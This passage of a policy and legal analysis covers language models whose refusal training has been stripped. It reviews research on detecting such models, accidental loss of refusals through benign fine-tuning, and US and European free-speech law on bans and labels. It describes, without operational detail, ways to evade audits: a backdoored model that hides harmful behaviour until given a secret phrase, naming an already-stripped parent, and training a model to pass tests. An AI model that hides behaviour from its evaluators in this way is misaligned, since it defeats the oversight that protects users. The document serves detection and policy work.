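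Volunteers in a trial may try harder than impulsive offenders or less hard than professional ones, so researchers would also need evidence from real cases. When the police seize a computer, they could record which model was on it, whether it still refused harmful requests and where the file came from. The suspect's search history and earlier chats might show whether a model with its safeguards intact had refused first. A few hundred anonymized records would show how often criminals downloaded a stripped model, stripped one themselves or never needed one.

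Hosts could supply the remaining evidence by restricting access to some stripped models before others, as in the trial described earlier. Download counts alone would not show whether crime fell. But the case for restricting public sharing would be strong if police records showed that most offenders had used models someone else had stripped, and the trial showed that many people stopped looking when a copy became harder to get. If offenders had mostly used intact models or stripped their own, the restrictions would burden lawful users and prevent few crimes.

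## Whether a stripped model can be detected if nobody declares it

A modifier who wanted to avoid a restriction or a label could upload a stripped model under a bland name with no description. The host would then have to work out from the file itself how the model had been modified. Researchers have developed several methods for this, which are accurate enough to pick out models for closer review but too error-prone to settle a case on their own.

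### Lineage, refusal and intent

To enforce the labeling rule against an uploader who declares nothing, a host has to show that the model was derived from another model, that it refuses fewer requests than its parent did, and that the uploader intended or knew this.

Any of these can be true without the others. A customer-service bot made from Llama has a parent but may refuse as much as Llama does. Messenger (2026) found in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with 95% of harmful requests, but that model is Mistral's official release, so no outsider had stripped it. A programmer who fine-tunes a model on harmless examples can also weaken its refusals without noticing. A host that checked only refusals would wrongly accuse Mistral and the programmer, and checking only lineage would lead it to wrongly accuse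 the bot's maker.

### Names, descriptions and links between models

The easiest method is to read what the uploader wrote. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, tried this on 2,436 Hugging Face models. Half were identified as uncensored by a directory or their own tags, and the other half had pages describing safety training. A search for words such as "uncensored" classified 74% of the models correctly, and a language model that read the pages classified 85% correctly.

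The team's own program, UFinder, did much better by also using the links between models and datasets. Many pages name the parent model and the training data even if they omit everything else. The page for ToxicHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, for example, does not mention whether the model has safeguards, but it lists a training dataset known to contain harmful material. UFinder maps these links and learns to infer a model's status from the model's page and from the models and datasets connected to it. On the labeled models, UFinder's precision (the share of flagged models that really were uncensored) was 98.85%, and its recall (the share of uncensored models that it found) was 98.86%.

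Lin and colleagues then ran UFinder on 17,104 models, and it classified 11,598 as uncensored. They tested 84 of these with 55 harmful requests each. The models complied 69% of the time on average, compared with 23% for 22 models that still had safeguards.

Some of the 11,598 models were not stripped, because they never had refusals to remove. One of these, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had almost 20 million downloads. About three-quarters of the 11,598 were compressed copies. Few were well hidden, since 15,732 of the 17,104 models had come up in searches for terms such as "uncensored" and "NSFW".

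UFinder's accuracy on undeclared models is unknown, because Lin and colleagues could measure it only on models whose status someone had already declared. It is probably much lower, since some of UFinder's mistakes involved pages with no description or links, and an uploader who wanted to hide a model's status would leave both out.

### Refusal tests

A host can test a model without relying on its page by running it and counting how many harmful requests it refuses. Lin and colleagues considered this infeasible for all of Hugging Face, which had 700,000 language models in June 2024, each taking at least ten minutes to install. That is about 117,000 hours, or 13 years on one machine. But at $2 an hour for a rented chip, it would cost about $233,000, which Hugging Face could probably afford, though a university team could not easily do so.

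A harder problem is that the result depends on the test. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 57% of harmful requests in Messenger's test, but *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports only 0.7%. The two tests used different requests. Messenger also graded answers by searching the start of each one for typical refusal phrases, while Cao and colleagues had other language models judge them. A host therefore can't set one pass mark for every model. It has to give the suspect model and its original the same test and compare the scores.

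Refusal rates also don't measure how harmful a model's answers are when it doesn't refuse. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) points out that a model can refuse most harmful requests and still be dangerous because of how it answers the few it accepts.

A dishonest uploader can also train a model to pass a safety test. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) made a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave seriously harmful answers to only 4.2% of the requests in their standard test, but to 63.3% when they added a secret phrase to the same requests. A host that ran the test without knowing the phrase would have passed the model.

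### Comparison with the original model

Messenger's scanner looks at a model's internal activity instead of its answers. It gives the model pairs of similar requests, such as how to build an explosive device and how to build a birdhouse. In a model with safety training, the harmful and harmless requests usually produce clearly different activity. If the difference is small, the safeguards may be missing. A scan takes 10 to 40 seconds, while Messenger's 20-request refusal test took two or three minutes.

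The scanner classified 10 of 14 models correctly, or 71%. One of its four errors was marking Mistral's official release as unsafe, which was arguably right given how the model behaved. More seriously, it failed to flag two stripped models. Comparing each model's activity with the original's exposed one of them. The other, DarkIdol, passed both checks even though it complied with 97% of harmful requests.

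Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, combined a similar comparison of activity with a comparison of the weights. The weight comparison uses a technique from *Watch the Weights* (2025), which subtracts one model's weights from the other's and examines the difference. Removing refusals tends to leave one concentrated pattern of change, but some harmless fine-tuning leaves a similar pattern, so Hurtado needed both comparisons. The weight comparison also helped find models made with Heretic, which the activity comparison could miss.

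Hurtado tested the audit on 57 stripped models and 37 that people had altered for other reasons. Given one random model from each group, the audit would score the stripped one higher 95% of the time. When Hurtado set the threshold for flagging a model using some model families and tried it on others, the audit detected 90% of the stripped models and wrongly flagged 11% of the rest. Messenger's basic scan detected 35% of the stripped models in the same trial.

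The false-alarm rate may be higher than 11% in everyday use, because the weight comparison cannot distinguish removing refusals from strengthening them, and none of the 37 harmless models had strengthened safeguards.

The audit also needs a trustworthy original for comparison. It can tolerate an honest mistake, such as comparing the upload with an earlier version from the same developer. But if an uploader names an already stripped model as the original, the upload will look like that model and the audit will find nothing. The host should therefore get the original from its developer and ignore the uploader's choice. Even then, a determined person can train a model to pass, as Hurtado did with one small model that still gave unsafe answers to all 20 test requests. Hurtado describes the audit as triage and recommends reviewing flagged models rather than rejecting them.

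### Tests for a model's parent

If a model's page doesn't list a parent model, as with hundreds of the pages 10a Labs found, the host has to find the parent before it can compare the two. File fingerprints can't identify the parent of a modified model because they match only exact copies. Lineage tests check for similarities between related models that remain after modification.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that compares only what models write. It gives a suspect model and its possible source the same short, random prompts and counts how often both produce the same next word or word fragment. Unrelated models sometimes agree too, so the test also measures how often the suspect agrees with a set of unrelated "control" models. Suppose the suspect agrees with Llama on 60% of the prompts and with the closest control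 on 35%. Over thousands of prompts, that gap is far too large to be chance, so the suspect probably comes from Llama.

With 3,000 prompts for each model, the test had 90–95% precision and 80–90% recall on more than 600 Hugging Face models. Carefully chosen prompts gave similar results with only 500. The results depend heavily on the controls. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision on the more varied of two collections fell below 10%, because a coding model can resemble another coding model without being related to it.

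*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) compares two models' weights directly, without running either model. The method removes a pattern that all trained models of this type share and compares what is left. It separated related from unrelated models perfectly in two small experiments, and it correctly classified ten public models built like Llama 2, three as related and seven as unrelated. But it works only on models with the same number and size of layers. *TokenPrint* (2026) reports a weaker result for a method based on models' word choices. Given one related and one unrelated pair, it would score the related pair higher about 85% of the time.

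Neither Nikolić and colleagues' measure of agreement nor Thakur and Khoury's score can show which of two related models came first. Dates usually settle this if one of the models is a developer's official release. They are less helpful with two amateurs' copies, because either could be a re-upload of something older. The host may need to know which of the two people removed the safeguards.

*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for inferring which model was fine-tuned from which. A model becomes better at predicting the examples used to fine-tune it, and models later derived from it inherit the improvement. If one model has traces of a medical dataset and another has traces of the same dataset plus a legal one, the second is probably the child. The method picked the right parent 74% of the time in families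 of seven to nine models. It needed the actual training examples, which an anonymous modifier is unlikely to share.

A developer could make detection easier by planting a hidden signature in its model before release, as *FPEdit* (2025) proposes. That would help with future models but not with those already released.

The evidence for these methods comes mostly from small models. Nikolić and colleagues used models of up to 4 billion parameters, and *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026), which looks for several ancestors at once, used models of up to 3 billion. Messenger's largest model had 9 billion. The models that would justify the strictest rules, such as GLM-5.3, are much larger.

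### Compression, merging and further training

Compression interferes with detection the least, which helps because most copies of stripped models are compressed. In Lin and colleagues' tests, compressed models complied with 68% of harmful requests and the uncompressed versions with 72%. Compressing a Llama model to about a quarter of its size changed Messenger's measurements by at most 4.4%. Thakur and Khoury could still recognize related models after compression, and FPEdit's planted signatures survived almost perfectly.

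Merging makes detection harder because a merged model has several parents. Lin and colleagues describe one, Konstanta-7B, that complied with 58% of harmful requests, while its two parents complied with 85% and 47%. Ogawa and colleagues leave merged models out of their study, and FPEdit's signature fades as the other model's share of the merge grows. A labeling rule could avoid the problem by requiring the "removed" tag on any merge with a tagged parent, unless a new test showed that the refusals had returned.

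Enough further training can hide a model's origins. Nikolić and colleagues note that their test loses power after heavy retraining, though the cost of retraining on that scale approaches that of building a new model. Much less training is enough to change how often a model refuses, whether or not the person training it wants that.

### Accidental loss of refusals

Qi and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2023 by fine-tuning two models on Alpaca, a widely used collection of ordinary instructions and answers that contains no instructions to stop refusing. The share of harmful requests that got a seriously harmful answer rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

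Newer models have the same weakness. Cao and colleagues made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight models, using only harmless data, and compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points in 84 of them. For instance, a Llama model that had refused to explain how to rob a bank began to list the steps after training on 1,600 Alpaca examples, but it still refused when given the same amount of training on mathematics problems instead.

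Training on narrow tasks such as mathematics and medical questions usually did little damage to refusals, although mathematics weakened one model's refusals by 23 to 35 points. Training on general instructions did much more damage. Using Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, to train a small add-on takes little compute, and it weakened refusals in all 21 runs. Retraining all the weights on general instructions left two models complying with between 41% and 84% of harmful requests. Deliberately stripped models complied with 80% on average in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, which falls within that range, though the tests were different.

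Chance also affects compliance. Cao and colleagues repeated each run with different random settings, and compliance differed by as much as 26 points between runs with the same model and data. Very little data may also be enough to weaken a model's safeguards. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) fine-tuned models on 100 harmless examples. Even the models trained on the examples that conflicted least with their safety training fulfilled more than 52% of harmful requests.

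These findings mean that nobody can tell from the weights alone whether someone intended to remove a model's safeguards. Qi and colleagues warned that someone could deliberately choose harmless-looking training data because it weakens refusals. If one person did that and another ran the same training with the same settings to make a better office assistant, the two sets of weights could be identical.

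People are unlikely to remove a model's refusals by accident when they edit its weights directly, so clear traces of such editing are good evidence that somebody intended the removal. But that person may not be the uploader, who could have fine-tuned someone else's stripped model without knowing what it was.

A host can partly solve this problem by telling the uploader what it found. In Cao and colleagues' Alpaca runs with the cheap method, the median rise in compliance was 22 points, just past the 20-point line suggested earlier for a compulsory warning. An uploader who never tested the modified model would not know this until the host sent the result. The host could then reasonably require a label or a competing test. An innocent uploader can easily comply, and refusing or lying would be better evidence of intent than anything in the weights.

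### False alarms among 100,000 uploads

Even an accurate test for stripped models produces mostly false alarms when such models are rare. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 models uploaded to a host are stripped, and a test detects 95% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It flags 950 stripped models and 4,950 ordinary ones, so only about one in six of its 5,900 flags is right.

The host can reduce false alarms by running a second check on the flagged models. This helps less if both checks tend to wrongly flag the same models.

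| Stage | Stripped models flagged | Other models flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| Second check, equally accurate, with unrelated mistakes | 903 | 248 | 78% |
| Second check that repeats 40% of the false alarms | 903 | 1,980 | 31% |

The last row is probably closer to what a host would see. An office assistant that lost its refusals by accident would fail a refusal test and might also look altered when compared with its original. The second check also misses some stripped models that the first one caught, so in this example 97 of the 1,000 escape instead of 50.

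The detection methods reported so far would do worse than the invented test. At Hurtado's rates for unfamiliar model families, the host would find 900 stripped models and wrongly flag 10,890 others, so about one flag in 13 would be correct. UFinder's error rate is much lower but would still produce more false alarms than correct flags. Its 98.85% precision was measured on a set in which half the models were uncensored, compared with the 1% assumed here.

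The computing is affordable for small models. At $2 an hour, Messenger's scan would cost at most about $2,200 for all 100,000 uploads, though the host would also have to load each model. Running a 50-minute refusal test on every upload would cost about $167,000. Hurtado's audit requires the full weights of both models, and one workstation got through only 71 of the 273 models in the collection. It would make sense to scan every upload and save the slower tests for models that look suspicious.

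Human review would be the most expensive part. At half an hour for each of the 5,900 flags, it would take 2,950 hours, or about a year and a half for one full-time employee. Most of that time would be spent clearing people who had done nothing wrong.

### Duties that weak detection can support

These error rates rule out automatic deletion and fines based on a test score. They also make it unreasonable to hold a host responsible for every undeclared stripped model on its site. Other duties can still work, because they apply where stripped models are more common or because they require less proof.

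Audits of large redistributors are the most promising. Suppose an account that often republishes stripped models has 1,000 files without a warning, and 200 of them are stripped. The same imperfect test would correctly flag 190 and wrongly flag 40, so 83% of its flags would be right. In many cases the host would not need the test. A redistributor has to pass on the parent model's tag, so the host only has to show that a file is a compressed copy of a tagged model. Lineage tests are good at this because compression changes a model so little. The host can then ask for the missing tag without having to show what the redistributor intended.

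The host could check a random sample instead of every file. If a redistributor had dropped the label from 10% of its copies, a random sample of 50 would have a 99.5% chance of including at least one unlabeled copy. A few missing labels might come from a faulty script, which the redistributor could fix. If labels were still missing at the next audit, the host would have good reason to suspend the account.

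Penalties for false statements also remain practical, because an investigator only has to rerun the test named on one label, not scan 100,000 files quickly. A regulator would still need evidence that the uploader knew the statement was false before imposing a serious penalty, such as messages, training data or a record of the editing program. Some uploaders who lied would avoid penalties, because a model that hides its behavior until it receives a secret phrase could pass the investigator's test.

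Businesses that use open-weight models have the easiest check to make. The homework company can test whether its finished tutor gives a 13-year-old dangerous advice about self-harm and other subjects that matter for children, without knowing who altered the model or why. It can also download the original from the developer, confirm the file's fingerprint and do the compression itself. A law could reasonably require a company that sells to schools to take both steps, because neither depends on a stranger's honesty about the model.

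## Whether free-speech law permits bans and compulsory labels

Even if hosts could detect every stripped model, an American court might strike down a law that banned these models or required labels on them. The First Amendment prohibits the government from abridging freedom of speech. Publishing weights may count as speech, and a compulsory label makes the uploader publish a statement the state has chosen. Other countries also protect expression, but American courts are unusually willing to overturn laws on this ground.

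The First Amendment limits only the government, so Hugging Face can delete any stripped model and Meta can forbid removing safeguards in its licence. But a court that awards damages is using the state's power, so if the retired nurse sued the hobbyist, the hobbyist could argue that publishing the model was protected speech. A host could make the same argument alongside its Section 230 defense.

A law's chances of surviving a free-speech challenge depend on how strictly the court reviews it. If publishing weights is not speech, the government needs only a rational reason to restrict it. If it is speech but the law targets what the weights do, courts usually apply "intermediate scrutiny". The law must then serve an important purpose unrelated to suppressing expression, without restricting much more speech than that purpose requires. A law that targets the content of speech faces "strict scrutiny",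 which few laws survive. The government must then show that the law serves a compelling purpose and is narrowly drawn.

### Court cases on computer code

The closest precedents concern ordinary computer programs. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), Judge Krause reviewed three of them before deciding a case about files for printing guns.

The first began in the 1990s, when the State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, publish the source code of an encryption program or the paper that explained it. Source code is the version of a program that programmers write and read. Computers run a translated version, called object code, that people can rarely understand. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court in California held that the source code was speech because cryptographers used it to exchange ideas.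 It took no position on object code. The court later withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled, so the ruling has no legal force.

*Bernstein* offers little help to someone who publishes model weights, because nobody reads weights to learn an idea. It would help Weidmann more, since programmers can read Heretic's source code. A ban on the program that removes safeguards might therefore be harder to defend than a ban on the resulting models.

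In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a professor wanted to post encryption code online to show how computers work. A federal appeals court in Cincinnati held that source code is speech, comparing it to a musical score that only musicians can read. Courts consider what the code can do at a later step, when they decide whether the government has a good enough reason to restrict it. AI researchers also exchange weights, partly to study how refusals work, so someone who modifies a model could argue that *Junger* covers weights too. The legal scholar Orin Kerr criticized the ruling, arguing that everything communicates information about itself. A padlock is not speech, for example, even though handing it to someone may be the best way to explain how it works.

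*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. A federal appeals court in New York treated both its source code and its object code as speech, because programmers could learn from either. The court still upheld the ban on distributing the program, because the law targeted its ability to unlock discs. The case is probably the most useful precedent for legislators, since a modifier could persuade a court that weights are speech and still lose if the law targeted what a model does without its safeguards.

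The gun case involves Defense Distributed, a Texas company whose files let anyone with a 3D printer make a plastic pistol without a serial number. *Is Code Protected Speech? (2026)* traces the long dispute, which continued after an earlier settlement. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files to anyone in the state who is not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. The company sued, and in February 2026 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia ruled against it.

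Krause wrote that the First Amendment can cover code, but courts cannot assume it does, because code is "inherently functional". A court has to consider what kind of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, the code's purpose and what it communicates, if anything. The company had not supplied enough facts to answer these questions and had declined a chance to add more, so the court did not decide whether the gun files were speech or whether New Jersey's law was valid.

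Most of these factors count against weights. They resemble object code, people load them into a program instead of reading them, and their main purpose is to make a computer produce text. But a modifier could offer better evidence than Defense Distributed did. Huihui.ai calls its stripped gpt-oss a "proof-of-concept", and a researcher could show that colleagues had used a stripped model to study refusals.

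### Three views on weights

Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that sharing weights is not generally protected, because people share them mainly for machines to run rather than for people to read. Weights are billions of numbers that even experts cannot interpret without running the model or analyzing it with other software. Trevino and Nikolich (2026) also argue against protection in *Securing the Weights*.

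Rozenshtein allows two exceptions. A person might publish weights to protest against AI regulation, and then a court should apply intermediate scrutiny. A restriction on weights might also violate users' rights by keeping them from using a model at all, just as a ban on selling a video game would violate players' rights. Rozenshtein answers that most people use models through a company's website and don't need the weights. That argument is less convincing for models with their safeguards removed, because people want them for requests that the main commercial services refuse. Services such as abliteration.ai answer some of those requests, but their customers have to send their questions to someone else's computer.

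The exception for users also depends on whether a model's answers are speech. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, argue that the answers are not speech because a model has no intentions, so users have no speech right to receive them. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) maintains that words strung together are speech. A court could protect a person's right to read a model's answers without deciding that the model has rights.

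Paradis (2024) makes the best case for protecting weights as speech, in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. Paradis separates a language model's weights, which are data, from the algorithms that use them. The weights represent a large collection of human writing, and choosing that collection takes editorial judgment. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC transcripts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that presenting a curated compilation of other people's speech is expressive, even when algorithms do the sorting. Paradis adds that weights can be speech even though people cannot read them, just as the music on a CD is speech even though people cannot read its grooves.

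The CD comparison is weak, as Paradis partly acknowledges. Unlike a CD, which reproduces a particular recording, a model can produce contradictory answers that nobody chose, and the person modifying it did not select its training data. But removing refusals can be an editorial choice. Someone who edits a DeepSeek model so that it will discuss Chinese politics changes which political views appear in its answers, and a ban on that edit looks much more like censorship than a ban on unlocking DVDs does.

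Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, takes a position between these two. Vagle considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections. This is sensible advice for legislators, because a court that later decides weights are speech could strike down a system without these protections, while including them would only add some procedure if weights turn out not to be speech. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) similarly told the Commerce Department that it might need to tailor its policies on open models to satisfy the First Amendment.

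### How four rules might fare

| Rule | If weights are not speech | If weights are speech |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on publishing any stripped model | Probably valid | Doubtful, because it covers many lawful uses |
| Ban on models marketed for crime | Valid | Probably valid if it requires intent |
| Licence required before release | Probably valid | Doubtful without strict limits on the regulator |
| Compulsory factual label | Probably valid for businesses, uncertain for hobbyists | Much the same |

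#### A ban on stripped models

The government would cite *Corley* and argue that it was restricting a tool. A modifier would reply that the law defines the tool by the content it will produce. If a court agreed with the modifier, it would apply strict scrutiny, and the government would need strong evidence that public sharing adds to the harm. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, partly because the state's studies showed only a correlation with aggression. Download counts and compliance rates for stripped text models would be similarly weak evidence of added harm. The government would have a better case against a stripped version of a model that was exceptionally good at hacking.

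A ban that applied only to removing refusals about explosives would spare the person who edited the DeepSeek model, but it would single out one subject, which makes strict scrutiny more likely. Legislators could partly avoid this problem by defining the banned models by their tested ability to help with an attack.

In July 2026 xAI asked a court to block Minnesota's law against "nudification" technology, and the case may show how courts treat a ban on an AI tool. Masnick, who condemns such apps, wrote in Techdirt that the law was "ridiculously overbroad" and pretty clearly unconstitutional.

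#### A ban on models marketed for crime

This rule has the best chance of being upheld, even if courts treat weights as speech. The First Amendment does not protect offers to supply something illegal or speech integral to a crime. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let murder victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals.

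Without such a concession, the government would have to prove intent, and an advertisement for a bank-scam model would be good evidence of it. The words "abliterated for offensive cyber" are more ambiguous, because legitimate security testers also attack systems. A law that treated those words alone as proof of criminal intent would probably go too far.

#### A licence before release

Government approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, resembles the licence that Bernstein challenged. Courts are especially suspicious of such "prior restraints" on speech, because a regulator can suppress a publication before any judge has found it harmful.

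In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, go to court to keep a film off the screen, and prove there that the law does not protect it. If the same rules applied to model weights, a regulator might have 30 days to approve a model or ask a judge to block it, and the judge would have to rule promptly. Thirty days may be too short to test a very capable model properly, so these speech protections could make the licence less useful for safety.

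The government's best argument would be that nobody can recall weights after release. In 1979 a federal judge accepted a similar argument and stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information. Requiring a licence to share models with their safeguards removed could fail for the same practical reason if other copies were already online. A licence requirement makes more sense for the first release of a dangerous model.

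#### A compulsory label

A compulsory label raises a free-speech question even if weights are not speech, because the label itself is speech. American courts are fairly willing to let the government require businesses to state facts about what they sell. The main precedent is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that the state could require him to disclose this.

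Under *Zauderer*, a required statement must be "purely factual and uncontroversial" and concern the business's own goods or services. It must also be reasonably related to preventing deception, and must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome. Some appeals courts accept other purposes, such as telling shoppers where their meat comes from. A label could prevent the kind of deception in which the homework company unknowingly built its tutor on a stripped model.

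The tag "safeguards: removed" is short and easy to check, but a modifier such as Weidmann, who regards refusals as censorship, could object to the word "safeguards". "Refusal training: removed" would be safer. A compulsory test score is more open to challenge, because someone has to decide which requests are harmful. If the state's test included a request for a poem praising Tibetan independence, like one of Sokhansanj's, the score would no longer be uncontroversial.

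*Zauderer* is harder to apply to a hobbyist who gives a model away, because it concerns commercial speech, which usually means speech that proposes a sale. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court rejected a rule that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors how much of the money reached charities. The required statement was purely factual, but the Court applied a much stricter test because asking for donations was not ordinary commercial speech. A hobbyist could rely on *Riley*, possibly even if they asked for bitcoin donations.

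The state could answer that the label describes a product and leaves the hobbyist free to criticize AI companies on the same page. This distinction seems reasonable, but the Supreme Court has not settled whether it is enough when the product is free. The label's contact field adds a separate risk, because in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) the Court protected a woman's right to distribute political leaflets anonymously. The host should therefore keep the hobbyist's address private.

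Legislators could reduce the risk by putting the legal duty on companies. A model service that charges for access fits *Zauderer* well. Hosts are also businesses, though they could object to having to make statements about other people's models. In *Riley*, the Court suggested that the state could publish the fundraisers' figures itself. The government could likewise test popular models and publish the results without compelling anyone to speak.

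### Proportionality in European law

European courts would put less weight on whether a file of numbers is speech. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression but lets governments restrict it if the restriction has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim and is necessary in a democratic society. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has a similar test. Judges mainly ask whether the restriction is proportionate: whether it does enough good to justify the burden, and whether a lighter measure would work.

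A one-line label requirement would probably be upheld, even if it applied to hobbyists, because it takes little effort to follow and leaves the model online. A total ban would be harder to justify if labels and access controls could prevent most of the harm. European judges tend to give legislators more discretion over commercial expression. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice upheld a ban on certain promotional statements on tobacco packaging, including accurate ones.

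### The ruling that would settle the American question

Defense Distributed has asked the Supreme Court to review its case. The company's lawyers argue in their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Blackman and Flores, 2026) that the Philadelphia court broke with *Junger* by considering what code does before deciding whether it is speech. A federal judge in Florida adopted the Philadelphia test on February 27, 15 days after the ruling. The Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026) shows that the Court asked New Jersey for a response, which the state filed on November 25. By early December, the Court had not announced whether it would take the case.

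A win for Defense Distributed would help modifiers, who could also say that their files do nothing until another program loads them. But it might not settle whether free-speech law protects weights. The petition concerns "communicative" code, and a court could still find that weights communicate nothing to people. The company also asks the justices to leave the validity of New Jersey's law to lower courts. And the justices could take the case but decide only a separate dispute over whether it belongs in Texas or New Jersey.

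To settle whether a law can restrict the publication of a language model's weights, the Supreme Court would need a case about such a law, with evidence about how people use the weights. It would have to decide whether publishing them is speech and, if so, whether a law aimed at what the model can do gets intermediate or strict scrutiny. To settle whether a hobbyist can be required to label a model, the Court would also have to decide whether *Zauderer* applies to someone who gives a product away.
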